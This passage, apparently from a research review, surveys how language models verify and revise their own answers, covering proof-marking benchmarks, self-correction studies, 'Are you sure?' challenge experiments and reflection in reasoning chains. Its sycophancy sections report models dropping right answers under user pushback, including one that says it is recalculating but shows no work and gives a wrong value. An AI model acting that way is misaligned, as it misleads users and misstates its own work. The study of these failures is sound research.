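Directing the models to the relevant part of the image didn't reliably help either. On questions for which doctors or other annotators had outlined that part, the researchers marked it or cropped the image to it. Both changes made the models accept fewer answers, but neither clearly improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

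### Frontier models marking proofs

The models in VeriMap are small, and its questions depend on seeing fine details. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested some of the strongest models of 2025 on mathematical proofs in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 80 recent olympiad problems and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked support or relied on an earlier mistake.

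The researchers then had 29 models mark the same steps. The published scores imply that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted about 21% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 56%, and Llama-3.3-70B about 90%. GPT-5 also accepted about 94% of the right steps, and the weaker models accepted hardly more. The weaker models mostly failed by marking nearly everything right. The ranking roughly followed the models' ability to solve hard mathematics, so a model may need some of the skill to solve a problem before it can find a flaw in a solution.

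The three models that wrote the proofs also marked their own. Gemini accepted 93% of the right steps in its own proofs but only 85% of those in GPT-5's, which could reflect some preference for its own reasoning. It also caught the smallest share of wrong steps in its own proofs, which, taken alone, would look like leniency towards itself.

But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of wrong steps in Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's errors were harder for another strong model to catch too. GPT-5 was better at catching its own errors than Gemini's, and Claude found errors more easily in its own proofs than in those of the two stronger models. The subtlety of the errors seems to have mattered more than whose they were, but with only three models and no adjustment like VeriMap's, the data can't rule out that models also have extra trouble catching their own errors.

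Pandit and colleagues also found that, on most problems, each model's verdicts on its own steps agreed with the experts' more often than its steps were right. The models therefore usually did better than a verifier that accepts every step, which would agree with the experts only as often as the steps were right. The researchers take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, but the result doesn't show that.

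More reasoning made these verdicts better. GPT-OSS 120B rose from 61 at low reasoning effort to 75 at high effort on a score that rewards a balance between accepting right steps and catching wrong ones. A majority vote over up to 16 low-effort checks by the 20-billion-parameter version didn't meaningfully help. Repeated short checks tend to miss the same flaw, which a longer check can find.

### Turning an answer into a small test

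VeriMap introduces a repair called MirageCheck, based on the idea that a check should look for evidence that could prove the answer wrong. It applies only to answers the model has already accepted, and it uses the same model throughout.

Suppose the model has answered that a scan shows a growth in the left lung. It first answers the question again without seeing that answer, and this time says the right lung. In the Contrast step, the model is given the two answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would decide between them, such as which side of the chest the growth is on. In the Measure step, the model is given the image and that question in a new session, without either answer, and records what it observes. In the Bind step, in another session, it is given the observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. If it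 doesn't pick the original answer, the system no longer accepts that answer.

The second answer therefore helps to choose what to look for but doesn't count as a vote. The observer sees neither answer, so neither can influence it. When the researchers showed it both answers, false acceptance rose by 3 percentage points.

MirageCheck reduced average false acceptance from 71% to 45%, though another table in the paper implies a fall from 73% to 40%. The models also accepted fewer right answers, with the scores implying a fall from 81% to about 64%. Even so, an acceptance became better evidence that an answer was right, multiplying the odds by about 1.44 instead of 1.15. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the verifier gain would rise from about 3 points to 8.

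MirageCheck needs about nine calls to the model per question, so some of the improvement could have come from extra computation. To test this, the researchers compared it with a majority vote over nine ordinary self-checks. On the cases where these two methods and a third, based on repeated solving, all gave a verdict, the vote accepted 76% of wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 56%. Randomly withdrawing the same number of acceptances also did worse than MirageCheck, because it removed too many right answers.

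A smaller experiment tested whether additional information helps even when it is irrelevant. The researchers asked whether a marked region lay in, for example, the left or right half of an image, and gave the verifiers one of the region's true coordinates. The models gave a correct verdict 48% of the time with no coordinate, 57% with the horizontal coordinate, which settles that question, and 44% with the vertical coordinate, which is irrelevant to it. The coordinates came from human annotations, so the result doesn't show that a model can always find the deciding evidence itself.

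The quality of the check matters more when a system uses the results to revise its answers. The researchers had each model answer, judge its answer and use that judgment to answer again, for up to five rounds. With ordinary self-checks, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it finished at 41.3%, so the better check prevented the loss but corrected few errors overall.

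## Experiments that ask the model to correct itself

In self-correction, the model's second answer replaces its first, so a mistaken review can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### How the first successes came about

Two methods from 2023 made self-correction popular. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model criticizes its own output and rewrites it over several rounds. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, a model that has failed at a task writes a note about what went wrong and tries again with the note in its prompt. Both teams reported large gains. Later that year, Huang and colleagues traced some of those gains to how the experiments were designed. They tested models from 2023, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

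Reflexion and a similar method called RCI used the answer key to decide when to stop. The model revised its answer only while that answer was wrong, so it could never replace a right answer with a wrong one, and each extra round gave it another chance to get the answer right.

Self-Refine had a different problem in a task where the model had to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't make clear that every concept had to appear, but in the feedback step the model was asked which ones were missing. Revision raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 82% on its first attempt, and Self-Refine's revisions lowered this to 75%.

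### Taking away the answer key

Huang and colleagues used three prompts to get an answer from the model, have it review that answer for problems, and then get an improved answer based on those problems. The model went through up to two rounds of review. The table shows the percentage of right answers on grade-school word problems, common-sense questions and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

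| Model and test | First answer | Revised, answer key decides when to stop | Revised twice, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, word problems | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, word problems | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Even the gains with the answer key are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its wrong answers to the five-option common-sense questions, but guessing at random among the options not yet rejected would correct 50% in two rounds.

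Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of the word problems. Its changes turned right answers wrong more often than wrong answers right, for a net loss of about 16 problems out of 1,319. Accuracy fell much more on common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often seem relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards one of them.

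More neutral prompts did less harm to the stronger models. GPT-4-Turbo started at 91.5% on word problems and 84.0% on common sense. After a prompt asked it to verify whether its answer was correct, it scored 91.0% and 83.5%, a loss of one question on each 200-question test. It's fair to conclude that revision didn't help GPT-4-Turbo, while every prompt tested on Llama-2-70B caused large losses.

A model can correct its answer even when it misidentifies its mistake. In one of the successful revisions, the question says that Christina invites 16 friends to a party and buys 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, at $2 each, because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests twice and answered $18. On review, it said its mistake was using 0.75 bags per guest, although the question gives that figure. It then redid the calculation and got the right answer, $24.

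### The same cost spent on votes

One round of review and revision takes three calls to the model, which could instead be used to generate three independent answers and take a vote. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a related method, multi-agent debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticize each other's solutions. On the grade-school word problems, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. A debate that used nine responses reached 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

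The paper doesn't directly compare the review prompts with a vote that uses the same number of model calls. In separate experiments with slightly different versions of GPT-3.5, a vote among three answers scored 82.5%, and one round of review, which also takes three calls, scored 75.1%.

### The arithmetic of revision

Revision changes accuracy in only two ways, by repairing wrong answers and by damaging right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the net change as

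change in accuracy = (share wrong × repair rate) − (share right × damage rate)

where the repair rate is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the damage rate is the share of right answers that become wrong.

The table uses made-up numbers to show what this means for models of different accuracy. Each model answers 1,000 questions, then corrects 30% of its wrong answers and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

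| First accuracy | Repaired | Damaged | Net change | Damage rate at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 30 | +90 | 20% |
| 90% | 30 | 45 | −15 | 3.3% |
| 98% | 6 | 49 | −43 | 0.6% |

A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers that it could spoil, so self-correction raises its accuracy only if it changes a much smaller share of right answers to wrong ones.

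Zhang's data from 29 open models contain a real case of this. Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school word problems and Llama-3.1-70B on yes-or-no reading questions both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones but gained 25.5 percentage points of accuracy, because few of its first answers were right. The larger model changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones but lost 1.1 percentage points, because 89% of its first answers were right.

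The gain of 25.5 points is also questionable because Llama-3.1-8B started at only 17%. A 2025 benchmark of self-correction methods measured 82% for the same model on problems from the same test, so the first prompt in Zhang's experiment probably got much less out of the model than it could do. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in Self-Refine.

### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen and colleagues tested finding errors separately from fixing them in a 2024 paper whose title gives the result: *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*. If this holds generally, models fail to correct themselves mainly because they can't find their errors, and a better source of criticism would make revision work.

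Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, again used old models and measured the steps of self-correction separately on 500 of the harder grade-school word problems. Li collected each model's wrong solutions, asked the model whether they were right, and separately asked it to check and correct them.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognized as wrong | Corrected in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
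| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% |

Claude corrected nearly three times as many errors as it recognized, so it must have made many of its corrections by working through the problem again, without first judging its original solution wrong. GPT-3.5's high recognition rate is hard to interpret, because Li tested only wrong solutions, and a model that rejected everything would score 100%.

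Li also asked the models to locate their errors, then gave them the locations they had named as hints. GPT-3.5 and Claude corrected fewer errors with the hints than without them. Tyen and colleagues gave models the true locations, so the two results don't conflict. A model that misidentifies the faulty step may change a step that was correct.

DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest of the three models, had the lowest correction rate. Li proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, that are harder to repair. That is plausible, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected five of 30 errors, so its true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%.

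### When correction works

By 2024, experiments had produced both positive and negative results. In a survey published that year, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues sorted the experiments by whether they were realistic and fair. They call an experiment unrealistic if it uses information that a real application wouldn't have, such as the answer key, and unfair if the first answer is worse than the model could have given with the same information and effort.

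Setting those experiments aside, they found three conditions under which self-correction worked:

- The task suits it unusually well, for example because the model can split its answer into parts and check each one separately.
- The model gets reliable external feedback.
- Developers have trained the model to correct itself, using a large amount of data.

"When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?" (Kamoi et al., 2024) found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks from prompts alone. It identified the feedback step as the bottleneck, as did Tyen and colleagues.

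External feedback helps only if the model acts on it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a tool that checks whether the web links in their answers work. In the final answers, 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, compared with 7.5% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

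### What a broad comparison found in 2025

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested eleven correction methods in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a NeurIPS paper. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, has about 100 questions from each of seven tests. The table shows how much some of the methods changed accuracy compared with a plain prompt, in percentage points averaged over several models. Chain-of-Verification has the model write and answer its own checking questions, and RARR looks for evidence on the web. The last column gives the average number of calls per question in a separate test on competition mathematics, which has no reported figure for Self-Refine.

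| Method | Word problems | Common sense | GPQA | Competition mathematics | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt, no revision | +5.5 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −2.5 | 1.0 |
| RCI | +0.5 | −3.7 | +1.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Chain-of-Verification | +5.8 | −1.4 | +18.9 | +4.2 | 1.0 |
| Self-Refine | +5.3 | +1.1 | +22.1 | +6.7 | – |
| Reflexion without tools | −18.8 | −16.1 | +0.7 | −10.1 | 3.5 |
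| Reflexion with tools | +3.4 | +2.3 | +8.3 | +6.2 | 4.0 |
| RARR | +2.5 | +0.6 | +18.3 | +7.7 | 2.0 |

Reflexion shows the value of outside information most clearly. It raised accuracy when the model had tools but lowered it on most tests when the model had none. Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification improved results without tools, which seems to contradict Huang and colleagues.

The largest gains are the least trustworthy. With the plain prompt, the models averaged 18.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Even GPT-4o scored only 22.5%. Many first answers must have failed for some reason other than difficulty, perhaps because the grader couldn't parse them, and a second pass could fix that without finding any mistake in the science. On word problems, asking for a chain of thought improved scores about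 as much as the best correction methods did.

Most self-correction methods also use more tokens. In CorrectBench's test of token use, a plain answer took 791 tokens on average, while most of the correction methods took between 1,460 and 2,185; the exception was RARR, with 533. The baselines were single answers, so CorrectBench doesn't show whether a majority vote over several answers would have been a better use of the extra tokens.

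Tie and colleagues also report repair and damage rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using Chain-of-Verification on HotpotQA, the model repaired 52% of its wrong answers and damaged 6.7% of its right ones. Its accuracy with the plain prompt was 88%, so the formula gives a gain of only about 0.2 points. On GPQA, it repaired only 32% of its wrong answers and damaged 8.1% of its right ones. But its accuracy with the plain prompt was also 32%, so the formula gives a gain of about 19 points.

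Tie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gain little from a further round of correction because they already correct themselves while solving a problem. Their evidence comes mostly from DeepSeek-V3, whose scores hardly changed. They count it as a reasoning model because its developers trained it partly on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, improved on most tests, but its first answers were unusually poor, with only 20% right on a programming test where DeepSeek-V3 got 92%.

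Zhang's study tests more reasoning models, with mixed results. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 corrected 130 wrong answers to word problems and changed 44 right answers to wrong ones. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 and made 31 wrong. However, Phi had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and about half of its first chains of thought reached it, so for those problems the second round was partly a chance to finish the reasoning.

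### Newer models

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models without giving them tools or answer keys. Self-correction produced the clearest gains on SAT, the general form of the 3SAT puzzle.

| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | Humanity's Last Exam, first answer | Humanity's Last Exam, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
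| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

(Gemini Pro was Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam.)

On SAT, the models could check a proposed solution against each condition in turn, and none changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. Kamoi and colleagues had called this kind of task exceptionally suitable for self-correction. On BBEH, a varied set of hard reasoning tasks, gains were also larger on average where two model judges considered the answers easier to verify.

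The revisions were very different on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its few right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. Its revised answer was therefore right 23% of the time when the first had been right and 12% of the time when it had been wrong, so the first answer made little difference. Four of the five models also started with accuracy below 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options, so changing their answers at random would tend to raise it.

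Gemini 3 Pro Preview started at 84% on BBEH's multiple-choice tasks, which left little room for improvement. It corrected 25% of its errors and changed 3.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, for a gain of about one percentage point. With the same starting accuracy and correction rate, changing 4.8% of its right answers to wrong ones would have cancelled the gain. Stav and colleagues didn't compare any of these results with a majority vote.

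Claude Opus 4.7 did better in a small test, *AstroAlertBench* (2026), in which models classify astronomical events from images and data. On a second pass, it reached 80% accuracy and changed no right answers to wrong ones, both with and without extended thinking. GPT-5.4 corrected some errors but also changed some right answers to wrong ones, with no significant gain, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy didn't change. The set had only about 35 items, so Opus started with fewer than 28 right answers. Even a model that changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones on average could review that many without spoiling any.

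### When a user asks "Are you sure?"

Users often trigger a revision unintentionally by expressing doubt. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, had ten models answer classification questions and then challenged every answer. On average across five wordings of the challenge, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 points. A plain "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23.

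Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell 6 points because 88% of its first answers were right.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, repeated the idea with newer models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They used two separate challenges, "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!"

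| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": repaired / damaged | "You are wrong!": repaired / damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 / 2 | 11 / 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 / 72 | 11 / 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 / 9 | 11 / 93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 / 6 | 18 / 14 |

The number of wrong answers corrected stayed between 6 and 18 throughout, while the number of right answers abandoned ranged from 2 to 93. Claude gave up 84 more right answers and corrected one more wrong one when the challenge became more forceful. The study was small and used one wording per challenge, and the rates vary a lot between experiments. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed only 4% to 11% of answers, while explicit false claims changed 15% to 34%.

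### Why a changed answer is weak evidence

Random variation alone can make a model change its wrong answers more often than its right ones, even if it detects no errors. In a hypothetical example, a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of samples, so in 1,000 conversations it starts with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. If it then draws a new answer independently of the first, it will change 60% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. In both cases that is 240 answers, so accuracy stays the same.

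Challenging a model's answer also hints that the answer is wrong, because people tend to question answers they think are wrong. A model trained on human preferences may have learned to change its answer when challenged. If its first answer to a yes-or-no question was wrong, changing it always produces the right one.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated these explanations by rerunning each conversation without the challenge. This control matters because some models change their answers even when nobody objects. The study tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, six of them on arithmetic problems with known answers. In each problem, the model had to track two counters through many rounds of a small program and determine whether one ended above a threshold.

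Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both changed many answers on these problems, but for different reasons. Sonnet showed new calculations in 15% of its replies when it was not challenged, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges. Between 85% and 94% of those replies with new calculations ended with the right answer. Sonnet changed wrong answers much more often than right ones.

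Haiku mostly changed its answer without showing any work. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Haiku switched in 98% of the replies that contained no visible calculation, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In one conversation, it had correctly tracked the counters through 54 rounds, but after the challenge it wrote that it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a wrong value.

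Sonnet's results show that a challenge can prompt a real check when the model has something to recompute. A model can't recompute a fact it has forgotten or mislearned. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 81 trivia questions that it had answered wrongly and still got wrong when asked again. Repeating the request up to the fifth turn corrected two of the answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. Telling the model only that its answer was wrong made it abandon right answers but corrected almost no wrong ones.

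When the user supplied the right answer, the model accepted it for 75% to 95% of the 81 questions, depending on the wording. It often accepted plausible wrong answers too, so accepting a correction doesn't prove that it recognized the right answer. Tran also gave four small and medium-sized open models a sentence retrieved from a document collection. The models corrected 67% to 76% of such persistent errors when the sentence contained the answer, and at most 12% when it didn't.

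## How reasoning models check themselves while they reason

Lu and colleagues found that reasoning models often interrupt their own solutions with "Wait" or "Let me check that" without being asked. In the passage that follows, the model might find a mistake, repeat the previous calculation or abandon a right answer. Researchers compare the model's answers before and after the passage to tell which happened.

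### How often a check changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 chains of thought for problems from five mathematics tests. Another language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of its marks. The researchers counted each stretch of text between consecutive candidate answers as a reflection.

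More than 90% of reflections ended with the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

Across models, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points from the first candidate answer to the final one, while reflections used 17% to 48% of the tokens. These figures understate the value of reflection, because many reflections follow a right answer and have nothing to correct. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, a gain of 3 points means it corrected a net 15% of its wrong answers.

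Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, found much the same for checks on intermediate results. They had GPT-5 classify the steps that four open reasoning models wrote while solving mathematics problems. Often about a third of the steps commented on the model's own reasoning. Some of these steps changed the strategy, and others rechecked an earlier result. In Qwen3-8B's solutions, 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

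If 95% of intermediate results are right, a perfect checker will confirm 95% of them, so a high rate of confirmation isn't a fault in itself. Both studies also found that models reflect more on easier problems, where they need it least, which is more worrying.

### Whether later answers are better or worse

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, argue that a reasoning model's first solution is usually its best. They tested five open models on the AIME 2025 competition and GPQA-Diamond, comparing the first solution in each chain of thought with the later ones. Their figures imply that when the first solution was wrong, later ones were right only 1% to 8% of the time. The models changed a right answer to a wrong one 2 to 24 times as often as the reverse.

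Kang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, even for the same model on the same test. They trained a small model to detect the first candidate answer and end Qwen3-8B's reasoning there. If later solutions did more harm than good, stopping early should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell on all five tests.

| Test | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy when stopped at first answer | Tokens saved |
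|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 29% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 23% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 37% |
| MATH-500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 49% |
| Olympiad Bench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 28% |

The two studies may disagree because they count different things. Kang and colleagues compare the model's first answer with its final one, whereas Jiang and colleagues seem to count every later solution. A model can try a second method, get a wrong result and still return to its first answer.

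On MATH-500, stopping early halves the number of tokens used but lowers accuracy by 3 points, which more than doubles the error rate, from 2.6% to 5.6%.

Cutting reflections more selectively loses less accuracy. Kang and colleagues trained a second small model to predict from the question alone whether reflection might fix a mistake. When it predicted that reflection might help, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate answer. This reduced the average accuracy loss from 3.8 points to 2.9 and still saved about a quarter of the tokens. Long and colleagues kept a record of past rechecks and interrupted a new one when similar checks had rarely found anything. This saved up to 20% of the tokens without lowering accuracy.

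### Checks in the middle of a solution

Checks that come before the first answer may be more useful. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to divide 1,260 chains of thought into steps and label how each step related to earlier ones. Three reasoning models and two ordinary ones produced the chains while working on mathematics, science and debating topics. The reasoning models checked a recent step about 19 times per chain and a whole answer six times.

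When one of these local checks led a model to contradict an earlier step, the new step was correct 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the earlier one. The changes therefore improved accuracy overall, although most of the contradicted steps had been correct. These figures cover only checks that changed something, so they are consistent with Long and colleagues' finding that most checks change nothing.

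The models' remarks about their own steps also gave some indication of whether those steps were correct. On mathematics and science questions, 78% of steps were correct when the model commented on them favourably, 66% when it expressed uncertainty and 46% when it expressed doubt or disagreement. Another language model judged which steps were correct, so all these figures depend on its accuracy.

About 80% of the wrong steps in the reasoning models' chains of thought had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6% contributed to a final answer that was still correct, and 14% led to a wrong one.

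Jiang and colleagues tested whether the timing of a check matters by inserting a prompt telling Qwen3-8B that there was an error in the early part of its reasoning. While the model was still working on its first solution, it made a real correction 67% of the time. In later solutions, it refused to correct the error 31% of the time, and 64% of the time it edited the text but kept reasoning from the same mistake, which leaves about 5% for real corrections.

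### The same error in two places

A model that misses an error may lack the knowledge to recognize it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In the external version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, such as 3 for 1 + 1. In the internal version, the user asks only the question, and the wrong answer is placed at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. A model that corrects the external error has the knowledge to correct the internal one.

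Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an internal error / accuracy after an external error)

and sets it to zero if the model never recovers from external errors. For example, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer on 65.2% of grade-school word problems after an external error, but only 1.9% after an internal one. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%.

The benchmark has three parts: 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 word problems with mistakes written by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder mathematics problems with real mistakes made by language models. Across 14 open non-reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Most closed models don't let outsiders write the start of a reply, but Tsui could test two from Anthropic.

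| Model | Questions | Right after external error | Right after internal error | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trivial | 82.2% | 69.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Word problems | 88.4% | 32.8% | 62.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Harder mathematics | 38.2% | 8.0% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Trivial | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Word problems | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
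| Claude Sonnet 4 | Harder mathematics | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |

The averages are 52.5% for Haiku and 41.4% for Sonnet. Sonnet's blind spot was largest on the trivial questions, where it almost always corrected a user, so a lack of knowledge can't be the cause.

### What happens when someone adds "Wait"

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the internal error and let the model continue. The table shows average accuracy for the 14 open models.

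| Condition | Trivial | Word problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal error | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Internal error, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Internal error, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| External error | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word adds no mathematical information, so the models must already have been able to make most of these corrections. Reasoning models, which often write such words themselves, had little or no blind spot. With "Wait" added, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 90.2%, almost the same as its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, at 90.8%.

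Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for training ordinary assistants, the median example contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from the first of these, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the examples were not mathematical, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics.

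Tsui also averaged the difference in a model's activations between the internal and external versions. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards the external version raised its accuracy on word problems with internal errors from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

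### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from the way errors spread through a network. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes at each token. Each new token multiplies the disturbance by a matrix, and the product of these matrices has a spectral radius ρ. The disturbance fades over repeated applications if ρ is below 1 and can persist or grow otherwise. They claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a correction word works if its strength κ, on a scale from 0 to 1, satisfies

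κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

They report that their predictions match measured blind spots with a typical error of 3.2%.

The proof assumes that each matrix has a limited effect, that the product has a single largest eigenvalue, and that each token's hidden state is the previous token's state plus a smooth function. The last assumption doesn't hold for language models, which add up results from layer to layer within each token and let each token draw on all earlier ones.

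The formula also fails in the case that matters, when ρ is 1 or more. The right-hand side is then zero or negative, so any word with any effect should remove the blind spot, and the formula can't explain why "Wait" works better than "However". The proof also treats external and internal errors as different kinds of input, but in Tsui's experiment both are ordinary text.

### Planted errors and real ones

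The results with "Wait" suggest that the models can correct their own errors but need a prompt to do it. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so "Wait" is always a correct hint. The benchmark doesn't measure how often it would make a model abandon a right answer, as "Are you sure?" often does. The two versions also differ in more than who wrote the error, because the model has to start a new reply after an external error but can simply stop after an internal one. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these differences.

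A more basic objection is that the model would not have made the planted error itself. A model that would never write 1 + 1 = 3 can easily see that it is wrong, but may not recognize a mistake that comes from its own misunderstanding. Tsui tested this with errors that three small open models had made and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

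Tsui treats this range as a minimum for the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. But the models still left about 90% of their own errors uncorrected when those errors were moved to the user's message. The large blind spot therefore applies mainly to errors that a model can recognize, and it may be unable to recognize many of its own.

### Reasoning that starts off wrong

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, planted whole passages instead of single errors. They used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Each passage was empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question or a slightly altered version of the original, or a wrong solution to the right question.

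When the researchers asked the models directly whether a passage was about the right question, the larger models recognized unrelated passages almost perfectly. They were much worse at recognizing wrong solutions, and worse at this than at solving the same questions from scratch.

The researchers then put each passage at the start of the model's own chain of thought and let the model continue from there. Accuracy fell for every kind of passage, by as much as 92% of its original level. Larger models weren't always better at recovering. When the passage was the first tenth of reasoning about an unrelated question, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

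To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures with these short passages. In 28 of them, the model carried on in the style of the unrelated passage. The model stopped to re-evaluate its work at least once in 29 of the 30, but it checked details of the wrong problem without noticing the mistake. In 16 of 30 successful cases, by contrast, the model noticed that its reasoning was about something else.

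Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for wrong solutions and for full-length reasoning about an altered question. Accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level. A general instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference. "Wait" works well after one obvious error but is much less effective when the model is continuing a long, mistaken argument.

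### Corrections that don't appear in the reasoning

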